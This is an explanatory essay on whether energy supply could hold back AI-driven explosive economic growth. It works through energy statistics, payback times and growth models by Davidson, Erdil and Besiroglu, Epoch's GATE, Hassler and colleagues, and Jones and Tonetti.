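# Energy supply as a limit on AI-driven explosive economic growth

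## What 30 per cent growth would ask of the energy supply

Explosive economic growth means growth of 30% or more a year in real gross world product, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. That is about ten times today's rate. Some economists and AI researchers think such growth could happen once AI and robots can do most of the work people now do. The economy would then need energy to run its factories, vehicles, buildings and computers, and more energy to make them. Critics doubt that mines, power stations and grids could expand fast enough to provide it.

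### The 30% threshold

The 30% threshold for explosive growth is a convention. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had already described "transformative AI" as AI that drives world growth to roughly 20–30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, used a stricter definition, under which output must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes rebounds, since an economy that lost half its output in a disaster and then grew by 60% would still be at only 80% of its old peak.

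World output has never grown at close to 30% a year. Output per head in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and every respondent in an expert survey Davidson consulted thought it 90% likely that growth per head would average less than 5% a year to 2100. Over the longer run, however, growth has accelerated by Davidson's account. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, then only a few hundred to reach 3%. He judged explosive growth this century plausible but far from certain. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

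AI that replaces labour would have this effect because people are the input that runs short today. A firm that doubles its machines without hiring anyone gets less from each extra machine, because somebody has to run it. Economists call an input accumulable if reinvesting output can raise its stock. Machines are accumulable but workers are not, since richer societies tend to have fewer children. If AI could do a worker's job, with robots for the manual part, factories could produce labour as well as machines. The economy could then expand both together, and neither would hold back the other. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, which assumes no technical progress, growth passes 30% a year if society invests a fifth of its output and an AI system equal to one worker costs about $15,000.

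Research could push growth higher still, because a discovery, unlike a machine, can serve every factory at once. An economy that doubles its machines and AI workers, and also has more ideas, can more than double its output. It can then invest in more AI workers, who find more ideas, so the growth rate rises. Davidson thinks a similar loop explains why growth sped up before about 1880, when more output still meant more people and so more ideas. However, the economist Charles Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), compares production to a chain of tasks and argues that growth speeds up only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. Energy could be a physical weak link. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves list it, along with land and capital, among the inputs that the economy may struggle to accumulate quickly.

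### How much energy the world uses now

The world used 655 exajoules of energy in 2025, according to the *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) from the International Energy Agency (IEA). That is an average of 20.8 terawatts (TW), and one terawatt is about the output of a thousand large nuclear reactors. Power stations generated 32,132 terawatt-hours of electricity that year, an average of 3.7 TW. Consumption was lower, at 28,600 terawatt-hours or 3.3 TW according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), because power stations use some electricity themselves and grids lose some on the way to customers.

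The 20.8 TW figure is primary energy, meaning energy as people find it in nature, such as coal or the heat of a reactor core, before conversion losses. The 3.7 TW figure is electricity, which is delivered energy, the form that reaches a motor or a furnace. The IEA counts 31 exajoules of nuclear supply in 2025, but reactors generated only 2,858 terawatt-hours of electricity, or about 10 exajoules. The other two-thirds left the plants as waste heat. The IEA counts solar power as the electricity generated, so the extra 600 terawatt-hours from panels in 2025 added roughly 2 exajoules to its count of new supply. A kilowatt-hour from a reactor therefore counts three times as much in the primary total as a kilowatt-hour from a panel.

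This makes primary totals an unreliable guide to how much energy an economy needs. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts 2025 supply at just over 600 exajoules, about 50 below the IEA's figure. Fossil fuels come to about 520 exajoules in both, so nearly all of the gap comes from how the two bodies count other sources. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* adds that the fossil share of primary energy, 86% in the Energy Institute's count, overstates what those fuels contribute to the economy, because combustion wastes roughly two-thirds of their energy. A country that replaces coal plants with solar panels uses less primary energy on paper while supplying the same electricity.

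### Growth rates and doubling times

Writers on this subject switch between two ways of stating growth, which diverge when growth is fast. An annual percentage compares one year's total with the last, while a continuous rate treats growth as compounding at every instant. The two nearly agree when growth is slow: 3% a year is a continuous rate of 0.0296 per year. At 30% a year, the continuous rate is 0.26. A continuous rate of 1 per year, which appears in some of the more dramatic estimates, is growth of 172% a year.

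An economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and one that grows 30% a year doubles in 2.6 years. The doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by the continuously compounded annual growth rate, so doubling every year takes a continuous rate of 0.69.

Continuous rates have one practical advantage, which is that they add and subtract exactly.

### The growth identity and a ten-year example

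Energy intensity is the energy an economy uses per unit of output. Total energy use is therefore output multiplied by energy intensity, and it follows that

growth of output = growth of energy use + rate of fall in energy intensity.

The growth rate of energy use equals the growth rate of output minus the rate at which energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output, falls. This holds by definition for any country and any period. In 2025, according to the IEA, world output grew by 3.1%, energy use grew by 1.3%, and energy intensity fell by nearly 2%, which was also its average annual pace from 2010 to 2019. The subtraction is exact for continuous rates, but for annual percentages it is an approximation that becomes very inaccurate when growth is fast. If output grows by 30% and intensity falls by 10%, subtraction gives 20% growth in energy use, but the correct figure is 1.30 × 0.90 =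 1.17, or 17%. Over ten years, that error turns a 4.8-fold rise into a 6.2-fold one.

Now let output grow at 30% a year for ten years. It ends 13.8 times as large (1.30 multiplied by itself ten times). The Energy Institute reckons that the world economy grew 14-fold over the last 75 years, so this is three-quarters of a century of growth in a decade. Energy use depends on how fast intensity falls in the meantime:

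| Fall in energy intensity per year | Growth of energy use per year | Energy use after ten years | Equivalent steady flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30% | 13.8 times today's | 286 TW |
| 2% | 27% | 11.3 times | 234 TW |
| 10% | 17% | 4.8 times | 100 TW |
| 23% | none | unchanged | 21 TW |

The 2% row assumes that energy intensity keeps falling at its recent rate. At 30% growth, the world would then have to add about 5.7 TW of primary supply in the first year, which is more than all the electricity it generates now and about 22 times what it added in 2025. At 20% growth, the bottom of Cotra's range, energy use would still rise about five-fold in the decade. To keep energy use flat at 30% growth, the world would have to cut intensity by 23% every year, and by the tenth year each unit of output would take 7% of the energy it takes today.

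An economy might come close to the 10% row for one decade by electrifying. Phil MacDonald, who heads the energy think tank Ember, writes in the Energy Institute's review that two-thirds of global energy supply is wasted as heat. If an economy replaced all of its fuel-burning with solar power and electric machines over ten years, and avoided all of that waste, its primary energy per unit of output would fall by two-thirds, or about 10% a year. That is an upper bound, since electric systems also lose energy. An economy could make this gain only once, so the next decade of growth would have to do without it.

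The energy needed for 30% growth also depends on what the growth consists of. Gross world product adds up goods and services at their prices, and a good can be valuable without taking much energy to make. An economy that grew mainly in software or entertainment would sit further down the table than one that grew in steel and robots. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, avoids this problem by measuring physical output in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He declines to convert his results into GDP, because full automation would upend the prices that any conversion relies on. His growth rates and Davidson's threshold are therefore in different units, and a given rate of physical growth probably requires more energy than the same rate of growth in gross world product.

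### Energy payback time

Power plants take energy to build, which limits how quickly a growing economy can add them. Energy payback time is the time a power system needs to produce as much energy as it took to make. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder (2026) gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make from raw materials and produces 10 megajoules a day, so its payback time is ten days. Real panels take much longer, and Binder puts the payback time of today's large silicon installations at about a year.

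To grow, an energy system must use a share of its own output equal to its continuous growth rate multiplied by its payback time. Growth of 30% a year is a continuous rate of 0.26 per year, so with a payback time of one year, about 26% of the energy produced goes into building more capacity, leaving 74% for other uses. With a payback time of two years, expansion takes more than half. This calculation leaves out the replacement of worn-out plants and the delay between making a panel and switching it on, both of which raise the share. The payback time also sets a ceiling on growth, because at some growth rate expansion would take all of the system's output.

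Binder counts a panel's output as the electricity it delivers. The more common convention counts primary energy, crediting the panel with the fuel that a thermal power station would have burned to make the same electricity. If that station converted a third of its fuel's energy into electricity, the panel in the example would be credited with 30 megajoules a day instead of 10, and its payback time would fall from ten days to a little over three. Published payback times are therefore comparable only if they use the same convention.

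### The dispute

People who expect energy to hold growth back point to how slowly supply has grown. It rose by 1.3% in 2025, and six-fold over the 75 years in which the economy grew 14-fold. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that economic activity is tightly coupled to energy and material use, and they expect the scale of an AI-driven economy to outweigh any gains in efficiency. Andy Cates, an economist at the data company Haver Analytics, thinks AI will not escape physical constraints without major breakthroughs in generating, storing or transmitting energy. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* contrasts the 18 to 24 months it takes to build a data centre with the seven to ten years or more that a high-voltage line routinely needs. Binder replies, in effect, that energy supply expands this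 slowly because workers are scarce. Once machines can build machines, they can also build power plants, and in his simulation of the transition electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. That is growth of 19% a year and then 41%, against 3% in 2025. The simulation assumes an AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, which does not exist. But the historical figures are also weak evidence of how fast supply could grow if a much larger economy were bidding for it. Energy use grew by 1.3% in a year when output grew by 3.1%, and an economy that wants only a little more energy will build only a little more supply.

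## Growth models that leave energy out or fold it into capital

Binder treats a power plant as a machine that other machines can build. Most economists who model explosive growth simplify in a similar way, usually without discussing it. Their equations include labour, capital and ideas, but either omit energy or count it as part of the capital stock, along with factories and trucks. This does little harm if investment can increase the supply of energy as readily as the supply of machines.

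### Inputs that grow with output

Davidson bases his case on accumulable inputs. He argues that labour, capital and technology were all accumulable for most of the last 10,000 years, and that labour would become accumulable again if AI could replace workers. Erdil and Besiroglu report that he tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if someone develops sufficiently advanced AI.

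Energy is not one of Davidson's three inputs. The usual reason for leaving it out is that it comes from mines, wells and solar panels, and investors can build more of those, so it looks like a product of capital.

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar growth rate in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, AI systems start out expensive and take only the jobs where their advantage over people is greatest, but later take most jobs. Output grows at 4.3% a year before machine intelligence spreads and at around 40% afterwards, roughly the rate at which computing capacity improves, which therefore limits growth in the model. An economy growing at 40% a year doubles in about two years, and the power supply for its machines would have to grow as fast, less any gains in their energy efficiency.

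### Research and returns to scale

Erdil and Besiroglu use two models. In one of them research drives growth, and output is

Y = A K^β

where Y is output, A is the level of technology and K is the stock of everything that investment can add to, including AI workers. The exponent β measures returns to scale. If β is 1, a 1% rise in K raises output by 1%; if β is 0.68, it raises output by 0.68%. Technology improves with research spending, I, but ideas get harder to find:

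growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) I^λ

λ measures how strongly research spending speeds up progress, and φ measures how much progress slows as the easy ideas run out. When research spending grows by 1% a year, technology eventually grows by λ/φ per cent a year. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated λ/φ at about 0.32 for the United States.

If β is 1, an economy that raises both its capital and its research spending by 1% gets about 1.32% more output, so its growth rate keeps rising. In the model, this hyperbolic growth makes output infinite at a finite date. It occurs when λ/φ + β exceeds 1, so with λ/φ at 0.32, any β above 0.68 is enough.

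Economists usually defend β = 1 with a replication argument, which says that output should double if every factory is copied exactly and staffed identically. But the copies also need electricity, ore and land, so the argument works only if K includes the power stations and mines and investors can copy those too. Where they cannot, β falls by the share of production that depends on inputs in fixed supply. If land and energy were completely fixed and had a combined share of 20%, β would be 0.8 and growth would still be hyperbolic. Fixed inputs would need a share above 32% to prevent that. Erdil and Besiroglu think this leaves a wide margin, because most estimates of returns to scale in today's economies are well above 0.68. However, the calculation holds the fixed inputs' share constant while everything else multiplies, and a scarce input's share can rise.

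### The price of an AI worker

The other model does without research. Output depends on workers L, human or artificial, and on capital K:

Y = A L^0.7 K^0.3

Society saves a fraction s of its output and spends the savings on capital and on AI workers, which cost c dollars each. Using US figures for output, employment and capital, Erdil and Besiroglu find that the best split of investment gives

growth rate = 1,262 × s × c^(−0.7)

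For growth of 30% a year, an AI worker must cost less than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the savings rate. If s is 20%, s^(10/7) is 0.10, which gives the $15,000 limit mentioned earlier.

About $15,000 is also Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of what it actually cost, at 2023 prices, to buy as much computing as a human brain does. They used Joseph Carlsmith's best guess, from a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. If it does ten times as much, which Carlsmith thought possible, the same formula gives growth of about 6%. But hardware prices were halving roughly every two and a half years.

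Electricity enters this model only as part of c, the price of an AI worker. In a footnote, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that an Nvidia H100 chip costs $30,000 and uses another $30,000 of energy over three years at 40% of capacity, so energy makes up half of c. That energy bill is generous, because an H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts and would use some 18,000 kilowatt-hours in three years even at full power, which implies a price of about $1.60 per kilowatt-hour. Most industrial customers pay around a tenth of that or less. Even doubling this high bill would raise c by half and cut growth by about a quarter, so expensive electricity alone would probably not overturn the result.

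A power shortage might matter, but the formula has no term for one. Because c is constant, electricity for the ten-billionth AI worker costs the same as for the first. A summary of the paper, Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, includes the caveat that rising demand could push up the price of computing hardware, and the same is true of power. On the footnote's figures, one chip does the work of 1.6 brains, so an AI workforce as big as the human one, about 3.6 billion, would need 2.2 billion chips. At full load they would draw about 1.6 TW, half the world's average electricity use in 2025, before counting cooling or robots. Power stations are implicitly part of K, which grows as fast as the AI workforce, so in the model electricity never runs short.

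The $15,000 figure also seems to be wrong. The chip and its electricity cost $60,000 and do the work of 1.6 brains for three years, which comes to $37,500 per AI worker, or $12,500 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure is close to this yearly cost, but the growth formula needs the full price of adding a worker to the stock. At $37,500, a savings rate of 20% gives growth of about 17% a year, and 30% growth requires a savings rate of about 33%. They also leave out depreciation, though they acknowledge that losing 30% of the stock's value each year would double the required savings rate. With both corrections, that rate would be around 70% at 2023 prices. Five more years of falling hardware prices would bring it back below 30%, so the argument still holds, but for the late 2020s.

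### The odds that land or energy gets in the way

Erdil and Besiroglu discuss energy among the objections to explosive growth that they consider. They accept that constant returns hold only when all physical inputs increase together, so growth might stall before it reaches 30% if investment cannot raise the supply of land, energy or capital fast enough. They say some such limit must eventually apply, and the question is whether it will apply soon enough to keep growth below 30%.

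They begin with a historical rule of thumb. Growth has accelerated about thirtyfold since farming began, and one new bottleneck, slow population growth, has appeared in that time. One bottleneck per thirtyfold acceleration implies a 40% chance of meeting another before growth becomes another ten times faster. The estimate is based on a single case, and they do not rely on it heavily.

They then look at each input. By their figures, the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and built-up land covers only 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold even with no gains in efficiency. A hundredfold rise over 20 years is 26% annual growth, so these limits would allow explosive growth, or something close to it, if full automation takes 20 years or less.

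The amount of sunlight determines how large an energy system could eventually become, but the 30% threshold is about how fast it grows, which depends on how quickly people or robots can build power plants. Erdil and Besiroglu's evidence on speed is about capital in general. They note that China's economy grew by around 10% a year for a long period and by about 15% at its fastest, and argue that explosive growth would need only twice that peak rate, with AI to help. They give no separate figure for power plants or grids.

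They consider it "unlikely", which they define as a probability of 10% to 33%, that bottlenecks from land, energy and slow-moving capital will block explosive growth. That range covers all three causes, so the probability for energy alone must be smaller. They think it "very unlikely" (1% to 10%) that fundamental physical limits, such as the minimum energy a calculation needs, will block it, partly because humanity uses only about 0.01% of incoming sunlight. They put the overall odds of explosive growth at about even, meaning 33% to 66%, if AI can do most or all work, and they call any figure below 20% unreasonably low. They warn against multiplying the separate odds together, because advanced AI that is good at getting round one bottleneck is probably good at getting round the others.

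Still, they seem unsure how to classify energy. Elsewhere in the paper they group it with capital and computing as something that reinvestment can expand, unlike labour. They also ask, among their open questions, whether their analysis of land and energy is flawed.

### GATE's optional fixed factor

Epoch AI, the research institute where Erdil and Besiroglu wrote their review, later built a simulation that anyone can run in a browser and described it in *GATE* (2025). The user chooses assumptions about how much computing full automation requires, how well tasks substitute for each other, and so on, and the program calculates growth. Its equation for output is

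Y = A T^(1−α−μ) K^α F^μ

T is the work that people and AI systems do, K is physical capital, and F is a factor in fixed supply, such as land or natural resources. The exponent μ is the weight of F. Users can set μ anywhere from 0 to 0.3. The default is 0, which removes F from the equation, so under the default settings natural resources never limit production.

Changing μ matters more in GATE than a fixed input does in Erdil and Besiroglu's research model, because GATE holds general technology, A, constant, so it cannot make up for a shortage. After full automation, with chips and software held constant, the growth rate is proportional to Y^(−μ/(1−μ)), so it falls as the economy expands. If an economy starts at 30% growth a year, a tenfold rise in output lowers growth to about 26% with μ at 0.05 and to about 10% with μ at 0.3. Improvements in chips and software would offset some of this decline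 until they reach their own limits.

In GATE, building quickly also costs more. At the default settings, expanding ordinary capital by 30% a year costs about 15% more than expanding it slowly, while expanding the stock of AI chips at that pace costs about 2.3 times as much. Epoch justifies the higher premium for chips by their long supply chain and the roughly two years it takes to build a chip factory. Power stations and grids count as ordinary capital, so the simulation treats them as easier to expand than chips. The earlier comparison of data centres with high-voltage lines suggests the opposite.

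GATE's only explicit energy limit is a cap on the heat that computers produce from electricity. Epoch sets the cap at 1% of the energy that Earth radiates each year, or about a hundred times the world's current energy use. This limits total computing in the distant future but doesn't affect how fast anyone can build generators. Epoch lists constraints that GATE's adjustment costs miss as future work, naming "energy requirements and electricity provision" as "one salient example".

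### Models from 2026

Newer models reach runaway growth by other routes with much the same inputs. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), production generates data, which lets machines take over more tasks. Growth stays finite if only data or only capital accumulates, but if both do, output can become infinite in finite time. Capital here means robots, data centres and computing power, with the electricity to run them taken for granted.

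Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask how society would pay for the transition to an economy without human labour. Their inputs are physical capital, human labour and "artificial labour", which does a worker's job but which investors can own and multiply like a machine. Automation cuts wages, which supply some of the savings that pay for more automation, so the process could undermine itself. It reaches what they call breakaway, and becomes self-sustaining, once income from capital and artificial labour generates enough savings to fund the next stage. An energy shortage could enter their framework only by raising the cost of investment.

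*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) states the underlying assumption explicitly, arguing that once AI can design and run factories that build more factories, nothing constrains this loop until natural resources become scarce.

### How the assumption could fail

Energy is accumulable in the sense that reinvested output buys panels, turbines and mines. But the models rely on the stronger assumption that investment keeps buying energy on roughly the same terms however fast the economy grows.

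Whether a shortfall matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Erdil and Besiroglu supply a formula for this, although they apply it to jobs that customers want humans to do. If one input cannot expand at all while everything else becomes unlimited, and σ is below 1, output can rise at most by a factor of f^(1/ρ), where f is the fixed input's initial share of production costs and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. If the fixed input is energy, with an illustrative share of 5%, the ceiling is 400 times today's output when σ is two-thirds and 4.5 times when σ is one-third. An economy growing at 30% a year would hit the lower ceiling in under six years. Erdil and Besiroglu regard one-third as pessimistic, citing estimates of 0.45 to 0.87, but those estimates are for capital and labour in the United States, not energy. A total freeze on energy is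 an extreme case. If energy supply grew slowly and σ were below 1, output growth would eventually fall towards the growth rate of energy, plus any gain in how efficiently the economy uses it.

The reassuring calculation with a constant 20% share also fails if the elasticity is low. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) analyses an economy in which automated production becomes almost free while land, energy connections and some other resources stay fixed or adjust slowly. Payments to the owners of those scarce resources rise if and only if automation reduces total real spending on automated goods. People then use the money they save to bid up the prices of the scarce resources. An energy connection that is a minor expense today could therefore become a major one. A grid operator's permission is also an unusual input, because a rich economy can offer more for it without getting it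 any sooner.

Energy limits could also weaken the research loop. In *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), the cost of producing and checking knowledge rises as ideas multiply, partly because of energy limits. Knowledge grows at a constant rate only if research productivity exactly offsets those costs, and growth slows if the costs are larger. The mechanism is plausible, but the equation contains no measured energy cost, so it doesn't show how strong the effect would be.

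Delay is the easiest failure to quantify because Erdil and Besiroglu built a version of their model to test for it. In that version, actual investment trails planned investment and closes about two-thirds of any gap within a set time. They argue that the effect is small enough to ignore next to their other uncertainties. But in their example, a delay of a few years cuts growth to about 62% of its original rate, so an economy that would have grown by 30% a year grows by about 18%, well short of the threshold. The table applies their equations to an economy that saves 20% of its output and would grow by 30% a year without delay.

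| Delay in investment | Growth at 20% savings | Savings needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| none | 30% | 20% |
| 1 year | 24% | 25% |
| 2 years | 21% | 30% |
| 5 years | 16% | 46% |
| 10 years | 13% | 72% |

With a delay of one or two years, a society with a high saving rate could still reach 30% growth. With a five-year delay, it would have to save about as much as the highest-saving countries do now, and with a ten-year delay, hardly any society could save enough. The equations apply the delay to all capital, whereas a late power line delays only the part of the economy that needs it. If firms can easily make do with less power in the meantime, the loss is small. If they cannot, new factories stand idle until the line is built, so the delay applies to everything that runs on that power.

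## Growth models in which energy is an essential input

Some growth models give energy its own place in the production function, beside everything else the economy uses. A common form is

Y = [(1 − a) X^ρ + a E^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, E is energy, and X combines all the other inputs, such as machines, buildings and workers. The parameter a is energy's initial share of total cost, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between energy and the other inputs. When σ is 1, the formula simplifies to the Cobb-Douglas function Y = X^(1−a) E^a, and energy's cost share stays the same however scarce energy becomes. When σ is below 1, the share rises as energy gets scarcer, sometimes by a lot.

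### A worked example

Suppose energy makes up 5% of costs, its supply never grows, and all other inputs grow by 30% a year. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, output grows at 95% of the continuous growth rate of the other inputs, or 28% a year. Freezing the energy supply therefore lowers growth by less than two percentage points.

With an elasticity below 1, the term for the other inputs shrinks towards zero as those inputs multiply, so output approaches the kind of ceiling described earlier. The ceiling is 20 times the starting level of output if the elasticity is 0.5, and about 2.1 times if it is 0.2. The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level.

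| Elasticity | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Ceiling | Energy's cost share after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 3.5 | 12 | 146 | none | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 3.3 | 8.4 | 18 | 20 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 1.27 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 91% |

The three economies look almost the same after a year, so we could learn little from a short burst of fast growth about which one we live in. The example's assumptions also favor growth, because the other inputs keep multiplying after output has stalled. In practice, building machines uses output, so the stock of machines would grow more slowly too.

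The growth rate of output is an average of the growth rates of the inputs, weighted by their cost shares. If energy supply grows by 3% a year and the elasticity σ is below 1, energy's cost share gradually rises towards 100% and output growth falls towards 3%. With σ = 0.5, output still grows by about 21% in the tenth year, 7% in the twentieth and 3.5% in the thirtieth. With σ = 0.2, growth is already below 10% in the fifth year. If energy efficiency also improved by 2% a year, long-run growth would be about 5%.

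### Rigid over a year, flexible over decades

Firms can do little to cut their energy use within a year of a price rise. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019) measured this response in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, using US data on coal, oil and gas since 1949. Energy's cost share is its price times the quantity used, divided by output. If the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs were 1, a higher price would reduce energy use enough to leave the share unchanged. Instead, the share followed the price closely, jumping after the oil shocks of the 1970s and falling sharply between 1981 and the late 1990s.

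Their two estimates of the one-year elasticity, 0.054 and 0.005, are both close to zero, which would mean that the economy combines energy with other inputs in nearly fixed proportions. In the worked example, an elasticity of 0.054 would cap output at about 1.2 times its starting level. The climate-policy models that Hassler and colleagues cite use elasticities of 0.4 to 0.5 over periods of five to ten years, which would put the cap between 7 and 20 times the starting level. Those values are modelling choices, although Hassler and colleagues think they broadly agree with the statistical evidence.

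Over six decades, however, energy's share of US output shows no obvious trend. Hassler and colleagues explain the contrast by directed technical change, in which researchers work on saving whichever input has become expensive. Setting the elasticity near zero, they calculate how much more effective each unit of energy became each year. This energy-saving technology improved by 0.1% a year before 1973 and by 2.54% a year afterwards. Improvement in the technology that makes capital and labour more productive slowed at about the same time, as it would if research effort had moved towards saving energy. A shift from manufacturing to services could produce a similar pattern, but manufacturing alone shows nearly the same break around 1973.

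In their model, society divides a fixed amount of research effort between the two kinds of technology. Without that choice, and with slow progress in energy-saving technology, energy's cost share would rise to 100%. With it, the share settles at a level that depends only on how much of one kind of progress society gives up to get the other. They estimate the long-run share at about 7%, or 14% if they measure the trade-off from swings over a decade or so. On the long-run path, fossil-fuel use per person falls by 1.5% a year, energy-saving technology improves by 3.5%, and consumption grows by 1.9%. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) found the same combination of short-run rigidity and long-run flexibility in a global model.

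This is good evidence that an economy growing at 2% a year can adapt to scarce energy, but much weaker evidence about one growing at 30%, which would double almost four times in the decade that firms need to replace much of their equipment. The fitted curve gives a rough upper limit on efficiency gains of about 18% a year, seven times the US rate after 1973, if every researcher worked on saving energy. Even at that rate, an economy with a fixed energy supply and a very low elasticity could not reach 30% growth. But no historical data lie near that end of the curve, and the model holds total research effort constant. Millions of AI researchers would raise the 18% figure, while physical limits on efficiency, which the curve ignores, would lower it.

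### The dispute over cost shares

All of these calculations assume that energy's cost share measures its importance to production. Some researchers think the share understates it by a factor of ten, and King (2021) summarises their case in *Interdependence of Growth, Structure, Size and Resource Consumption*. Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr, and separately Reiner Kümmel and Dietmar Lindenberger, added energy to capital and labour as a third input and chose the weights that best reproduced historical GDP. Ayres and Warr measured energy as useful work, the part of primary energy that ends up as motion, heat or light where people want it. These studies put energy's output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when energy use rises by 1%, at roughly 0.4 to 0.7.

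That would change the first row of the worked example. If energy's weight is 0.4 and its supply is fixed, 30% annual growth in everything else raises output by only 17% a year. If the weight is 0.7, output grows by 8%. Output has no ceiling, but explosive growth would require energy supply to grow at close to 30% too.

Mainstream economists reply that if 1% more energy raised a firm's output by 0.5% and its costs by only 0.05%, the firm would buy more energy until the extra gain matched the extra cost. It is hard to see why firms would pass up so large a profit for decades. Economists also doubt that such a fit can identify the weights, because capital, energy and output have all risen together, and energy use rises partly because output does.

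The other side can answer that firms cannot usefully buy more energy without also buying equipment that runs on it. A haulage company that doubles its diesel purchases without buying more lorries gains nothing, so the textbook condition that each input is paid the value of what it adds to output need not hold.

The lorry example may be better evidence for a low elasticity of substitution than for a high weight on energy. Suppose energy's cost share is 5% and its elasticity of substitution is 0.05. Losing 10% of the energy supply would then cut output by about 1.5%, three times the loss in the Cobb-Douglas case, and losing 20% would cut it by about 7.5%, seven times the Cobb-Douglas loss. A small cost share can therefore correctly measure the value of one more barrel and still badly understate the damage from a large shortage. The useful-work estimates imply that even the 10% cut would reduce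 output by 4% to 7%. Both accounts imply that explosive growth would be limited, because output cannot grow much faster than energy supply for long unless efficiency improves very fast.

### A model with fixed proportions

King's own model, HARMONEY, allows no substitution between inputs. It has two industries, one that extracts a natural resource and one that makes machines for both. Machines use the resource to run, and new machines are partly made from it. The resource regrows like a forest, up to a fixed maximum. The model also tracks wages, prices and private debt.

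The growth rate rises at first and peaks after 30 to 40 simulated years. As the resource runs down, each unit takes more effort to extract, until the economy needs all it can extract just to maintain existing machines and people. Net investment then falls to zero. Before that, GDP grows faster than resource use, a pattern that resembles world data since the 1970s. King concludes that physical limits cause this partial separation of growth from resource use, and that people are wrong to see it as a way of avoiding those limits. More efficient machines increase the separation, but the separation also appears in simulations where efficiency never improves.

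HARMONEY is not calibrated to any real economy, and the way its simulation ends follows from the assumption that no investment can raise the maximum amount of the resource. For an economy that runs on sunlight, the equivalent maximum is around a thousand times current energy use, so the model is of little use for predicting the next few doublings. If the short-run estimates above are right, its fixed proportions describe a single year fairly well, but probably not several decades.

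### Whether energy is a weak link

Jones's weak-link argument uses the same algebra as the worked example. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, divide production into tasks that people or machines can do, and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. At that value, perfect automation of software, about 2% of US GDP, would raise output by less than 1%. Perfect automation of all work done at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise it by just under a fifth. If 5% of tasks could never be automated, output could reach at most 3.6 times its current level.

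Jones and Tonetti support the low elasticity with figures on computers. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. When the elasticity is below 1, an input that becomes abundant earns a smaller share of income. The value of 0.3, however, comes from studies of capital and labour.

They also estimate that US businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth since 1950 if machines had taken over no new tasks after that year. This figure relies on a language model to identify which tasks machines had taken over, and their bounds weaken considerably if machines actually took over tasks half as fast.

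In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues past trends. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that growth reaches only 13% by 2040 even in the fastest scenario, and predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to come sooner. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes such bottlenecks.

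The only inputs in Jones and Tonetti's model are capital and labour, so energy is not among its weak links, and the slowest-growing links are tasks that people still do. They estimate that gains in people's productivity at a given task, together with other general sources of progress, have added nothing to US business productivity since 1950. Effective energy supply, which counts both extra energy and better efficiency, grew by about 3% in 2025, so on past trends energy is a much faster-growing link than human labour. Energy might matter more later, because growth explodes in the model only when machines take over the last human tasks, and an economy could still be short of power at that point.

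### Energy that machines can make

Energy would stop limiting growth if machines could expand its supply as fast as the economy grew. Lemoine (2025), in *Climbing the Energy Ladder*, works out when that is possible by adding one energy source at a time to a standard growth model. The model has no technical progress, so growth can come only from capital, population and energy.

Lemoine begins with firewood and crops, which need land. Because land is fixed, output per person falls as the population grows. With coal, more miners and machines can open new mines and get more out of existing ones, so energy can keep pace with the population. Output per person then stays constant without technical progress, and even slight progress makes it grow. Lemoine calls this energy-enabled growth, because energy permits growth that something else causes.

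Underground pressure sets the flow from an oil or gas well, and extra workers cannot raise it. Producing more requires drilling new wells, which takes energy. One cited estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs in resource extraction at 0.42, although it is imprecise. If the true elasticity is below 1 and each well yields too little energy, the economy cannot spare enough energy for drilling, and output per person shrinks.

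These results assume human workers. In the coal case, energy and output grow at the same rate as the workforce, which suggests they would grow by 30% a year if the number of AI workers did. Unless deposits were effectively unlimited, however, companies would also have to find new ones at 30% a year. Solar panels avoid this condition because factories make them and suitable sites are plentiful.

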